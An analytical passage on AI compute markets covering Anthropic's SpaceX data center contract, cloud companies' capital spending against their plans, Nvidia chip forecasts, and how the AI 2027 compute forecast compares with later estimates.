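SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus lists a contract under which Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use the Memphis data centers. Inter Capital points out that either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion of the contract's $45 billion total is firm at any time. Later deals made the $45 billion figure out of date. Reuters found up to $84.5 billion in Anthropic's draft prospectus, and the public version gives up to $120.5 billion for deals signed between May and October.

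Converting the $1.25 billion into chips at an ordinary market price gives an implausibly high number. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, Anthropic's payments would cover 1.14 million H100e. Google rents another 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX, or about 275,000 H100e if they are Blackwells. Together, the two tenants would be using slightly more than the 1.4 million H100e that the two sites had in total in mid-2026, leaving nothing for SpaceX's own AI lab. At the price Google pays, about $4.60 per H100e-hour, Anthropic's payments would cover around 370,000 H100e, or all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which is consistent with the contract.

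In 2024, Elon Musk said a cluster of 300,000 Blackwells would be operating by the summer of 2025. Based on SpaceX's descriptions of its two Memphis sites, they had about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. That is equivalent to only about 220,000 Blackwells, and many of the chips were Hoppers, so the number of Blackwells was lower still.

OpenAI's prospectus isn't public. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed it confidentially on June 8, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the share sale in 2027. For now, the leaked accounts for 2025 are the best substitute. The Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors. About 81% of the cost of revenue went to Microsoft, but some of that may not have been for computing, so the accounts can't confirm or refute the reported cloud bill.

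### Spending plans and actual spending

Cloud companies have mostly spent more than they planned. AI 2027 lists the capital spending they had announced for 2025 by that spring. Alphabet had announced $75 billion and spent about $90 billion, or 20% more. Meta had announced $65 billion and spent $72 billion, or 11% more. Microsoft's $80 billion can't be compared with the around $110 billion it spent in calendar 2025, because the $80 billion was for AI data centers in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025.

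The same thing has happened in 2026. The combined plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by 13 to 16% between January and October, though higher memory prices account for some of the increase.

Microsoft is the exception. Its September-quarter spending was below its forecast, partly because of late deliveries. When deliveries are late, an analyst who uses quarterly guidance to estimate when chips arrive will put the date too early.

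Forecasts of Nvidia's sales for the year to January 2026 were too low for revenue and too high for the number of chips. In late 2024, one forecast put data-center revenue at $177 billion, but the actual figure was about $194 billion, 10% more. An estimate of Nvidia's 2025 output from around the same time included about 5 million Blackwell chips. Nvidia's own count to October 2025, adjusted to cover the fiscal year, suggests about 3.9 million. Customers spent more than expected but got fewer chips because each chip cost more than the forecasts implied.

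### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 estimated in April 2025 that the world had about 10 million H100e, and forecast 100 million by the end of 2027. There is no official world total, so the forecast can only be compared with other estimates. Epoch AI's estimates are the obvious choice, but they aren't fully independent of the forecast, because AI 2027 took its rate of improvement in chip efficiency from Epoch AI's historical trend.

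The forecast's starting point is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that makers had sold chips equivalent to a total of 10 million H100s by some point in the first half of 2025. For later dates, the forecast's accuracy depends on whether "available" computing means chips sold or chips running.

| End of | AI 2027 | Chips sold | Chips running, with a lag of one to two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
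| 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million | 12–16 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | About 53 million | 33–42 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | About 136 million | 85–108 million |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The five largest makers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly shipments keep growing 2.5-fold a year, as they have since 2024, the makers will ship 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027.

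Compared with chips sold, AI 2027 was 10% too low for 2025 and is on track to be about 25% too low for 2026 and 2027. Compared with chips running, it was too high for 2025 but looks about right for the next two years. Sales are probably the fairer comparison, because AI 2027 built its totals from chip production. AI 2027 also counts each B300 as more H100e than this comparison does, and using its definition would make the shortfall against sales somewhat larger.

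The low forecast may come from a single assumption about advanced packaging capacity. AI 2027 projected that capacity would double each year but used 1.65-fold growth to allow for more difficult manufacturing. It multiplied this by a 1.35-fold annual improvement in chip efficiency to get annual growth of 2.2-fold. TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 1.87-fold in 2025, and industry forecasts implied similar growth for 2026. Multiplying 1.87 by 1.35 gives 2.5, the growth rate that Epoch AI observed. The exact match is partly luck, but AI 2027's allowance for manufacturing difficulty seems to have been too large.

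AI 2027's spending forecast was also low. It forecast global spending of $600 billion on AI data centers in 2026, which is less than the combined capital spending plans of four companies, although those plans also include warehouses and ordinary servers.

#### Individual companies in 2025

AI 2027 was less accurate about who would get the chips. It also forecast how many H100e each of the big buyers would add in 2025, and three of those forecasts can be compared with Epoch AI's estimates:

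| Company | AI 2027's forecast for 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.2 million H100e | 3.6 million |
| Meta | 1.6 million | 1.5 million |
| xAI | 1.3 million | About 0.4 million |

AI 2027 based its estimate for Google on the company's $75 billion spending plan, which turned out to be too low. It also assumed that Google would pay $20,000 per H100e, only slightly less than other companies. But Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for a v7 TPU, or roughly $5,200 per H100e. Servers, networking and Google's Nvidia purchases raise the average cost per H100e, but probably not to $20,000.

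For xAI, AI 2027 relied on an announcement that the company would spend around $30 billion on AI servers in 2025. The forecast implied a fleet of about 1.5 million H100e by the end of that year, more than twice the size of the actual fleet. SpaceX's Memphis sites reached 1.4 million in mid-2026, so the forecast was about six months early.

### Which way the errors lean

Press reports of a developer's annual spending were the most accurate, at least for Anthropic, falling within 10% of the filed figures. The developers' chip counts for the end of 2024 were 20% to 70% too high. Announced deals were the least reliable. Their combined prices left out almost half, or more, of what Anthropic had committed to spend, and chips arrived in Memphis long after the scheduled dates.

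Forecasts of spending have tended to be too low, and estimates of how much computing a developer had on a given date have tended to be too high. Both errors are common in a boom, when companies keep raising their budgets but buildings, power and new chips arrive late. Adjusting for these errors is reasonable while the boom lasts. But if demand fell, companies would probably spend less than planned, and an analyst who still added 15% to every budget would make the error larger.
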